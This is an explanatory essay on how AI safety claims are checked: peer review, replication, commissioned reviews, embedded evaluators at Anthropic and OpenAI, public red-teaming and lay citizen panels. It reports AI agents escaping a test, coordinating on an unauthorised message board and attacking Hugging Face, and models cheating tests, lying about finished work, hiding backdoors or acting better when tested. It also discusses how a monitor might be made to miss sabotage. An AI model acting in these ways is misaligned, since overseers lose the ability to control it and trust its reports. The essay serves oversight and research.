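A panel can decide how many hours of staff time a cancelled scan is worth, but it still has to trust the researchers' figures for how many harmful acts each monitor catches. People who did not produce those figures can check them in several ways, each of which finds different mistakes.

### Five checks on one claim

Suppose a company reports that its monitor catches 95% of an AI agent's attempts to sabotage computer code. A peer reviewer reading the paper before publication might notice that the figure rests on 38 catches out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. But she would miss a bug in the experiment's code because she never ran it.

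A team that replicates the study runs the experiment again, ideally with its own agent and acts of sabotage. If the monitor catches only 70%, the first result probably depended on the examples the company happened to choose.

In a commissioned review, the company shows an invited expert some of the unpublished evidence behind its claim. The expert might find that the company left out a test in which the monitor did badly. An auditor checks whether a company follows a rule or keeps a promise, and might discover that staff had switched off the monitor for a tenth of the agents.

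An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access, so he can follow a model through its development. He might learn that training had rewarded the agent for evading the monitor, in which case the 95% figure could be misleading even if the company had run the test perfectly.

| Check | What the checker sees | Who usually pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The paper, and any code or data the authors release | Nobody, since most referees are volunteers | Editors or conference chairs |
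| Replication | The published method and any released materials | The replicating team's own funder | The replicating team |
| Commissioned review | Internal evidence that the company agrees to show | The company, or the reviewer's donors | Both sides, by agreement |
| Audit | Records that show whether the company met a standard | The company under audit | Whoever wrote the law or contract |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal systems, records and staff, within agreed limits | The company, or the evaluator's donors | The evaluator, though the company may redact some details |

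### Peer review and replication

Machine-learning conferences use software to match papers with referees, largely by comparing each paper with the referees' own publications. Referees can also bid for papers they want to read. An alignment paper therefore tends to reach people who write similar papers. These referees have several papers to read in a few weeks and seldom rerun the experiments. ICLR, a large conference, posts its reviews online, so outsiders can at least read the objections.

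LessWrong holds a yearly review in which members nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them and vote. The delay gives readers time to see whether a claim held up. But the reviewers are self-selected and come from the same community as the writers.

Replication can show how far a well-known result extends. Hubinger and colleagues had found that safety training could fail to remove a planted backdoor. Later in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues planted backdoors that switched on when a model read news headlines from after its training data ended. Further training on good answers worked well against these backdoors but poorly against those with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. The original finding held, but whether safety training removes a backdoor evidently depends on the kind of trigger. One member of Price's team worked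 at Anthropic, as Hubinger did, so this check was only partly independent.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes a pilot study of how common independent checks are. The study covered ten papers: four on training with human feedback, three on safety testing, two on models' inner workings and one on robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim.

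Ten papers are very few. With no positive cases among n papers, the statistical method in the study puts the top of the 95% confidence interval at:

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

None of the ten papers had independent verification, but the upper limit of the interval is 27.8%, so the result is compatible with more than a quarter of alignment papers having it. If a sample of 30 also contained none, the limit would fall to about 11%. The interval accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled. Navaie classified all ten alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two readers, is under way.

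The pilot also misses checks of a paper's main claim that were made after publication, because the paper could not have cited them. Hubinger's first manuscript, for example, could not have cited Price's study. The pilot therefore suggests that alignment teams seldom arrange verification before they publish, but even a larger sample wouldn't show how often others check the work afterwards.

### A proposed code for alignment research

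Navaie proposes that researchers, funders and publishers adopt eight principles:

- **Transparency:** register the plan in advance and release the code, data and models, with documented exceptions for dangerous material.
- **Full reporting:** publish failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
- **Proportionate claims:** claim no more than the evidence supports.
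- **Independent verification:** have at least one separate team try to overturn any major safety claim.
- **Stewardship:** keep versions of the data and models that others can find and use later.
- **Organised scepticism:** make attempts to break a result routine, and publish what they find.
- **Uncertainty accounting:** keep an up-to-date list of assumptions and known gaps, with estimates of the remaining risk.
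- **Epistemic hygiene:** label speculation as speculation. The paper's scoring guide replaces this with "decision relevance", which means saying what decisions a result can and cannot support.

Exploratory work would need to meet only a few of these, but a claim that justifies releasing a model would need to meet all eight.

To see whether anyone could apply the code, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met) on each principle. All eight scored 0 for both full reporting and uncertainty accounting. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored "near zero" in every group, but the paper's table gives averages of 0.75 for four papers on human feedback, 0 for two on safety testing, and 1 for each of the other two, or about 0.6 out of 2 overall. Some papers probably earned partial credit for releasing materials that would help others check them.

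A second reader scored three of the papers and agreed with the first on 83% of the individual scores. This is some evidence that readers can apply the scoring guide consistently, but the scores are weak evidence about the field because Navaie chose the papers as illustrations and the newest dates from 2023. Nobody has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more reliable.

Researchers could also satisfy a checklist without doing careful work. One of Navaie's remedies is a lottery, in which a publisher or funder picks some major safety claims at random for an independent team to test, so a laboratory could not protect itself by volunteering its strongest result. If one claim in ten were picked, a laboratory that made ten unsound claims would have a 65% chance of having at least one of them tested.

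A company that pays for those tests by itself gives its competitors an advantage. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. For a fund the size of the Alignment Project, that would be £1.35–2.7 million, enough for a few serious replications. It would also give outside statisticians a financial reason to examine the field.

### Reviews of company risk reports

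Companies now invite outsiders to check some of their written arguments that a model is safe enough. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR saw an unredacted draft of a review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold.

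METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on, but could not publish the answers at the time. Such a review can expose a bad argument or missing evidence, but it is much less able to detect a false answer from the company. Readers who cannot see the answers have to trust both organisations.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's next risk report that covers the danger from models that automate research and development. METR released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Publishing both versions lets readers see how METR's opinion changed.

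A review of this kind isn't an audit. The earlier post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that METR had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR's staff are also part of the field.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, METR published an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Nobody could have discovered this by testing only a released model.

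Two METR employees and one researcher from another non-profit did the work on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back, for six days in all. Three people each reading one message a minute for six eight-hour days would get through 8,640 messages, or about an eighth of the total.

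The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they reported had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read the magazine's criticism with care, but the investigators acknowledged these problems themselves.

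An invited investigator can also examine only what the invitation covers. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A careful report on that attack alone can't show whether he is right about the other 79.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

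Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because a company may have been using the model internally for months, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And a model that can detect a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Apollo Research's business is evaluating AI systems, and it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its reasons are sound.

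On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge within hours. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

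METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can redact limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR may object publicly to redactions, and compares the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside banks.

This should let METR catch errors that a commissioned review would miss. If Anthropic reported that monitors covered every agent, METR's staff could look for an unmonitored one instead of asking Anthropic to confirm the claim. But people who work in the same office for months may start to think alike. Bank supervisors face the same risk, and some rotate their examiners between banks to reduce it.

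### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. That comes to about 500 working days, compared with 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation in the summer. The team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

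METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to study whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

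Several safety researchers said that these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

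An employee who doubts a safety claim may be an evaluator's best source, but she is unlikely to speak up if her employer will hear about it first. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to add people to the list, that this work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of what it may publish about its work with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

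Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its own limits as essential. The right is a valuable safeguard because it lets readers be suspicious of a conclusion when the evidence for it is missing, but it doesn't replace that evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which no law required of OpenAI, but thinks it plainly fails to meet the September pledge.

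### Testing independence

Readers of a report from one of these evaluators should ask who appointed them, who paid them, what they could see and who controlled publication. An evaluator may do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

The companies appointed all of these evaluators. Anthropic says that an evaluator needs relevant expertise and should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic also decides who meets them.

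METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it. It would still lose access to that company's unreleased models, and for an organisation that studies such models, access is almost as important as funding.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a reason to protect the partnership. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

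Financial auditing shows the risk of checking a company's work while doing other business with it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. Nothing suggests that Accenture would overlook a fault in Anthropic's models, but readers can't easily tell. With a rule against such mixed relationships, they wouldn't have to guess.

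Goodfire's findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but they serve more as help with OpenAI's research than as a check on it. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience for the findings, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which he takes as a sign that money isn't the company's main motive.

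The timing of publication also matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set out in September for outside assessors include giving a company time to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers commonly allow this time, because publishing a flaw immediately can help attackers. But a company could release a model before the report on it is published. A fixed deadline would help, as would a rule against releasing the model before the report appears.

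### Could a rival believe the report?

Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a company's competitors, let alone a rival government, if the company chooses them and they judge it by its own thresholds. If Anthropic announced that its evaluators were satisfied, OpenAI would still have to wonder whether Anthropic had picked lenient evaluators or an easy standard.

Neither company seems to have answered this directly, but their arrangements suggest a partial answer. METR now works with both, so each company knows an evaluator examining the other. METR could also publish measurements instead of a verdict. If it reported how often a monitor missed sabotage, OpenAI could apply its own threshold to Anthropic's figure.

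This would work best if METR had similar access at both companies, but it does not. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI itself describes the assessment as narrower than the one METR had proposed. The Chinese government would also have little reason to trust an American non-profit chosen by American companies. It would probably need inspectors that both governments had accepted.

### Voluntary accords and legal duties

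On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of keeping that promise and did not mention Altman's stronger promise, according to Mowshowitz. The accord's promise is vague enough that a company can keep it while giving outsiders quite limited access, so the accord may make modest arrangements look sufficient.

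A law can require AI developers to have audits, as one in Illinois does for the developers it covers. But the requirement achieves little unless the law also covers who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and what gets published. If a company can hire any auditor it likes and keep the report private, the public learns only that an audit took place. The audit standard also matters, because a company with a poor safety plan can pass an audit that only checks whether it followed the plan.

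In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues that the US government should be able to send investigators into a laboratory after an incident, and that a few people from an independent organisation should work there permanently, reading internal messages and questioning executives. He wants them to examine the whole company, because many dangers come from how people make decisions rather than from any particular model. The company would no longer choose its investigators, but their independence would depend on the government, which may want its country's companies to win the AI race.

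### Volunteers who try to make models fail

The evaluators described so far are all specialists, but the public can also test models through public red-teaming, in which volunteers try to make a model misbehave. In August 2023, at the DEF CON computer security conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people attacked eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They had more than 17,000 conversations with the models on 21 challenges. In one challenge, they tried to extract a hidden credit card number. In another, a student persuaded a model that 9 plus 10 is 21.

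A crowd of volunteers can find failures that a small team would not think to look for, because the volunteers speak different languages and know different insults, rumours and scams. But a crowd trying to cause failures can't show how often they occur in ordinary use. Volunteers might break a model in one conversation out of six when it fails in only one out of ten thousand conversations about recipes. They also see only a chat window, so they would be very unlikely to find a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase, even over many thousands of conversations.

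The organisers of such events also have considerable control over what counts as failure. At DEF CON, they wrote the challenges beforehand, and judges decided which attempts had succeeded. Volunteers could invent new attacks, but they could not earn points for showing a kind of harm that the challenges did not cover. They still had more freedom than the paid raters in Anthropic's 2022 study, who also worked within a design set by others.

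Some scholars call the volunteers at these events "experimental publics", temporary groups organised to judge a technology while people still disagree about how it should behave. Organisers usually want one of two kinds of feedback from them. Instrumental feedback turns complaints into something engineers can use, such as a set of test questions or a rate of needless refusals. Deliberative feedback, which a company can exclude even while collecting a great deal of instrumental feedback, starts from a single bad answer and leads to a public discussion about what the system is for and who should be responsible for it.

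A February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historic Black neighbourhood of Tulsa, Oklahoma, left more room for discussion. Participants attacked the models and also explored how people might use them in important areas of Black life. People who start from their own uses can report useless advice as a failure, even if the model broke no rule.

An alignment team could combine the two approaches. Volunteers could spend most of a day testing for harm as the team defines it, which would give researchers results they could compare across models. They could spend the rest of the day reporting failures that fit none of the team's categories, and a citizens' panel could decide which of these to add to the next test. The team would have to agree to publish any additions it rejected, with its reasons. Otherwise it would still have the final say on what counts as failure.

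## What makes alignment research hard to open to lay reviewers

A citizens' panel that decides which failures a team should test for needs to understand those failures, which takes a fair account of them, access to the evidence, and enough time to reach a view while the answer still matters. All of this is difficult in alignment research, and some of it will get harder as companies use AI to do more of the research.

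### Understanding the research

Publishing a study isn't enough to let outsiders judge it. Philosophical work on transparency separates three conditions. Openness means the information reaches the people who need it. Comprehensibility means they can understand and use it. Explicitness means the researchers know what they ought to explain and can put it into words.

A laboratory can be completely open about its work and still leave outsiders unable to understand it. If it releases 50,000 raw conversations with a model, few people will find the dozen that matter. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that transparency about the algorithms governments use can leave citizens dependent on experts, and proposes a kind of explanation that would help the public scrutinise power.

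Experienced researchers' judgments are hard to make explicit because they rest partly on habits and hunches. If a researcher distrusts a result but can't say why, a colleague may pick up the reason by working beside her for a year, but a panel of lay reviewers won't find it in a document.

### What lay people can judge

Nobody seems to have tested how well lay people judge alignment findings. The nearest evidence comes from psychology, where researchers have repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the original result.

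Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short, plain descriptions of 27 well-known findings and asked them to predict whether each would hold up when another team repeated the study. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 52%, because 14 of the 27 findings had held up.

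The participants did much better when they agreed with one another. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, the team's own summary, participants largely agreed that ten of the findings would hold up, and nine did. They largely agreed that another four would fail, and all four did. Their opinions on the remaining 13 were divided and gave little guidance. In Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), two members of the team suggest that researchers treat strong public disbelief as a warning sign and collect more evidence, but they do not think common sense can replace the evidence.

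In a later, less encouraging experiment, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022, *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*) showed 405 online workers the abstracts and methods of psychology papers, with no expert to put them into plain words. The workers took the task seriously enough to give the correct number of participants in 92% of their answers, and about two thirds of the time they said they understood the main claim at least in general terms. But for each of the 89 papers, their average prediction was that the result would hold up, and only 36 did.

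The two experiments used different papers, and Wang and colleagues left out the results sections, so the comparison can't prove that plain descriptions caused the difference. But it does show that people can follow a paper fairly well and still not know whether to believe it.

Asking more reviewers does not correct an error that they share. If 41 people were each right 59% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 88% of the time. But Wang and colleagues averaged about 50 answers for each paper and gained nothing, because most people leaned towards trusting what they read.

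Specialists also make mistakes at this task. In the four forecasting projects that Wang and colleagues review, researchers were right 66% of the time on average in surveys and 73% when they bet on the results. Lay people given a plain description and a statement of the evidence were almost as accurate, though on a different mix of studies.

Lay reviewers would probably do worse on alignment research than on studies of human behavior. A lifetime's experience of how people behave helps them judge a claim about envy or generosity, but hardly any of them have comparable experience of a language model's internal calculations. Alignment teams can still describe their studies plainly and say how strong the evidence is, both of which seem to have helped lay reviewers judge behavioral studies.

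Lay people seem better placed to judge a trade-off than to predict a result. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, that each spent five days on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The 36 jurors chose between three imaginary systems. One did worse than human experts but explained its decisions fully, another matched the experts and gave partial explanations, and the third beat the experts but explained nothing.

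Thirty-one jurors chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients, but only 9 chose it for sifting job applications and 8 for criminal justice decisions. Jurors reasoned that an accurate diagnosis saves lives whether or not anyone can explain it, but that a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and that explanations help people find and correct a system's biases. Van der Veer and colleagues note that professionals often assume the public cares more about explanations in healthcare than these jurors did.

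The jurors couldn't challenge the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The organisers made up the accuracy figures to give them clear choices, and some computer scientists deny that an accurate system has to be opaque. The survey study *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* also told its participants, before they chose, that accurate systems are often harder to explain. Its participants put accuracy first, as the jurors did in the medical cases, but neither group could ask for a system that was both accurate and explainable.

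### One finding, rewritten for a panel

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite a result from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.7. On impossible coding tasks, the model tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. A briefing for a citizens' panel might put it like this:

> Companies use AI systems to write computer programs. Researchers gave one of these systems programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and an automatic test checked each answer. The system tried to trick the test in about 45% of attempts.

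Most people could understand that, and every sentence is fair. But the plain version loses several things that could affect a verdict.

| Words in the briefing | What a reader loses | How it could mislead a panel |
|---|---|---|
| "tasks that nobody could complete honestly" | How often real tasks are like this | Members may think the system cheats in 45% of its everyday work |
| "In about 45 of every 100 attempts" | The words "by default", and the number of attempts | Members won't know that different instructions might change the rate, or how precise it is |
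| "tried to trick the test" | Who decided what counted as a trick, and by what rule | Members may picture deliberate fraud in cases that specialists would dispute |
| The whole briefing | Why anyone would set an impossible task | Members may dismiss the result as unfair to the system |

The organisers could restore the first three details in a few more sentences. The last is harder to restore. Bowkis and colleagues treat impossible tasks as the extreme case of a pattern in which bad behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. Specialists have to judge how much they can learn about ordinary cases from the extreme one, and they may not be able to explain how they do it.

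Comparisons need even more care. Bowkis and colleagues also report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of cases. The 45% figure measures cheating on a test rather than lying about the outcome, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's model was more honest, though a panel that saw them side by side might conclude that it was.

The best safeguard is to test the briefing on people before the panel meets. The organisers could ask twenty readers how often the system would cheat in 100 ordinary tasks. The correct answer is that they can't tell from the briefing. If most answer "45", the organisers need to rewrite the briefing.

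### Who writes the briefing

A briefing can steer a panel even when everyone understands it and everything in it is true. From the same test results, a writer who wanted stricter rules could report that an AI system tried to cheat in nearly half of its tests, while one who wanted looser rules could report that the system usually didn't try to cheat, even when honest success was impossible.

One remedy is to have two teams with opposing views each write a page from the same evidence. Each team then marks every statement on the other's page as agreed, disputed or misleading, and the panel receives both marked pages. Members can use the agreed statements as shared facts and question witnesses about the disputed ones.

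Two alignment researchers who write opposing briefings on a result may still share an assumption that a sociologist would question, so the panel also needs a page from someone outside the field. Giving both briefings equal length can make a fringe view look like half of expert opinion. The organisers should therefore tell panel members roughly how many specialists hold each view, if that is known.

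Letting the panel choose witnesses also limits the organisers' influence, but members can't ask for someone they have never heard of. In the British juries, the social enterprise that ran the process recruited the expert witnesses. Some argued for a position and others gave a neutral account. An alignment panel could choose from a long public list that shows each person's employer and views, and critics of the laboratory could add names to it.

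The British juries also had an independent oversight panel of three people, chosen because they knew the subject and had no stake in the result. They checked the scenarios, witness instructions, slides and questionnaires for bias towards either accuracy or explanation. The people who designed and ran the juries took no part in interpreting what the jurors said. In alignment, almost anyone who knows the subject well has ties to the field, so an oversight group should include a critic of the laboratory and an expert in public deliberation. It should also be able to postpone the lay panel until the organisers fix a biased briefing.

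Organisers could test how much a briefing swayed the result by giving two panels different versions, but small panels can differ even when they follow the same process. When the Manchester and Coventry juries voted on job applications, 6 of 18 jurors in Manchester chose the system with the partial explanation, compared with 14 of 18 in Coventry, although both juries had followed the same process. A cheaper and more reliable test is to show each version to 500 people in an online survey. A difference of more than about six percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

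### When researchers play to the audience

Having to explain themselves to outsiders can also change what researchers do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that people who know the public will read everything they write may hide their real reasons and offer more acceptable ones. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the effect can be worse, because experts may stop acting on reasons that outsiders can't understand and so lose much of what made them worth consulting.

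His examples include Charity Navigator, which for years rated American charities largely by how low their running costs were. Donors found the measure easy to understand. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting these costs, sometimes so far that they could no longer do their work properly.

An alignment team that reports to a panel might similarly favor work that is easy to present. Reading through strange conversations with a model may be the best way to find a new kind of fault, but a bad feeling about a conversation is awkward to report to forty strangers. A falling failure rate on a standard test is much easier to report, so the team might spend its time lowering that rate, even if its members privately thought the test was poor.

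Nguyen also doubts that longer discussions would solve this. He argues that no realistic meeting would give climate scientists enough time to teach the public the statistics and modelling they would need to judge a climate model themselves.

Nguyen's argument is strongest against simple public scores. A panel that can question a researcher for several days can judge the work in more detail than a donor looking at a rating, so it should distort the work less. Nguyen also accepts that secrecy protects bias and corruption as well as expertise, and that close monitoring may be worth its drawbacks when the stakes are high and distrust is well founded. Safety research by a company that wants to sell the model comes close to meeting these conditions.

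A panel can reduce the damage by asking for a researcher's record as well as her reasons. Suppose she writes down, before each of 20 experiments, whether she expects the model to misbehave. If she is right 16 times and the standard test 11 times, the panel has grounds to take her next hunch seriously, even if nobody can explain it. Other specialists can examine her technical reasons, which they are more likely to understand.

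### Two reasons for secrecy

Companies withhold some alignment results for commercial confidentiality, to keep competitors from learning things like how they trained a model. They withhold others because they are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safety training. Outsiders should distinguish these reasons because the public has an interest in keeping dangerous instructions secret, but much less of an interest in protecting a company's lead. Asking who would be worse off if the information came out can help tell them apart.

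Navaie proposes a four-level scale of disclosure that covers both kinds of secret. An invented example illustrates the scale. Researchers discover that certain comments in computer code cause a company's monitor to overlook sabotage by an AI agent. The monitor misses 80% of the sabotage with the comments and 10% without them.

| Level | What Navaie's ladder releases | What that means here |
|---|---|---|
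| L0, public | Code, data, tests and overall results | The two failure rates and the number of tests |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without its dangerous parts, and the reason for removing them | The full paper, with the wording of the comments blacked out |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who accept conditions | The comments themselves, for two independent teams that will check the result |
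| L3, delayed release | A notice now, and the material when the risk has fallen | The comments, once the company has repaired the monitor |

One study can use several levels at once. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish their trial plans and side effects but not how they make the drug.

Navaie would have a committee decide what counts as dangerous. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. If the subject involved trade secrets, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but a claim to reduce catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer. Claims that a company uses to justify deploying a model would go to a standing body that keeps minutes.

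For each restriction, the committee fills in and signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger
- which level of the ladder applies
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

For the invented finding, the committee might write that any dishonest programmer could copy the comments without special skill, and that redacting them would prevent most of the harm. It might add that it will reconsider in six months or when the company has fixed the monitor. A public log would record the level, the date, the categories of material withheld and who signed.

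Suppose the company also wants to hide the 80% failure rate because it would alarm customers. A hospital that relies on the monitor sees "failure rates" among the withheld categories in the log and objects. Under Navaie's procedure, a new committee must then review the decision, and at least half its members must have had no part in making it. The form doesn't list lost sales as a reason to withhold information. A high failure rate might encourage attackers to look for a weakness, which could justify withholding the figure for a few weeks during repairs, but not permanently.

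The hospital could object only because it could see from the log that something was missing. Without a log, a company could call any embarrassing result a hazard, and nobody outside the company would know.

### Lay members who can't explain their votes

Navaie's smallest committee has no lay member, although one could help with part of its job, which is to weigh the danger of misuse against the harm of leaving a hospital unaware that its monitor fails. But if each reader of the dangerous material had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 3% with a committee of three, and adding a panel of 40 would raise it to 35%.

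Two or three members could see the material on the panel's behalf, though this would reduce public trust somewhat. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, in which a vetted lawyer called a special advocate examines secret evidence for someone who isn't allowed to see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with that person. A lay member under a confidentiality agreement would be similarly restricted in what she could tell the public. If she voted to keep a result secret, people who suspected that the company had won her over couldn't check, and she couldn't explain her worries to them if she voted against secrecy.

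The confidentiality agreement should therefore cover only the dangerous details. The reviewer should be free to say how she voted, whether she saw everything she asked for, and whether the company's reasons were about safety or money. Her duty to keep the details secret should end when the committee releases them.

The full panel often doesn't need to know the secret. As in the example of the code comments, specialists could write an invented case with the same stakes, and 40 people could discuss it in public and agree on a rule. The two or three members with access would then check that the real case resembled the invented one. They would have to trust the specialists on some technical points, but the public could at least read and criticise the rule.

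### Slow panels and fast models

The meetings can be short, as the British juries finished in five days, but preparation takes much longer. A new panel might need roughly four weeks to write and test the briefing, six to recruit members, four for weekend meetings and one to write the verdict, or 15 weeks in all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, put the median time a model spends in the lead at about seven weeks in 2026, so the leading model would probably change twice before the panel reported.

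Companies go on selling a model after better ones have come out, and a fault in it may well recur in its successor. A late verdict from reviewers can therefore still be useful, though not for deciding whether to release that model.

A standing pool of members would save the six weeks of recruitment, and reusable background material might save another two. That still leaves seven weeks, so panels also need questions whose answers will still hold after the model is replaced. For example, the amount of staff time worth spending to prevent one cancelled scan depends on patients and hospitals, so a new model doesn't change it.

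Even a panel's settled answer can go out of date as AI systems change, and a company might go on citing the panel's approval for a much more capable system than its members had in mind. To guard against this, the panel could list the changes that would require it to meet again, such as AI agents gaining the power to spend a hospital's money. A few members could check every month whether any of those changes had happened.

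### When specialists become outsiders too

A lay reviewer who can't follow a study can usually turn to a specialist who can. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this may change as AI agents take over more alignment research. Under a widely discussed plan, each generation of agents would do much of the research needed to make the next generation safe.

Their argument is that the research has to end in a judgement about how likely the next model is to be covertly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can safely find out by putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and deliberately faulty models, and judge how much these reveal. People are often wrong about such things without realising it. An agent that learns from human approval will therefore tend to make the mistakes that humans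 miss, even if it isn't secretly working against anyone.

AI agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read carefully, and their mistakes may be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it. Eventually, some arguments for a model's safety may depend on concepts that no human can understand.

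Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all share an assumption nobody has noticed. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming before anyone reads the papers. Suppose also that a paper would always be reassuring if the model were safe, and would be reassuring half the time if it were scheming.

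If the ten papers are independent, a scheming model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all of them, so ten reassuring papers would reduce the chance that the model is scheming to about 1 in 4,100. If the papers all depend on the same assumption, a scheming model passes all ten half the time, and the chance that the model is scheming falls only to 1 in 9. The reader has the same ten papers in both cases, and each may be sound when judged alone.

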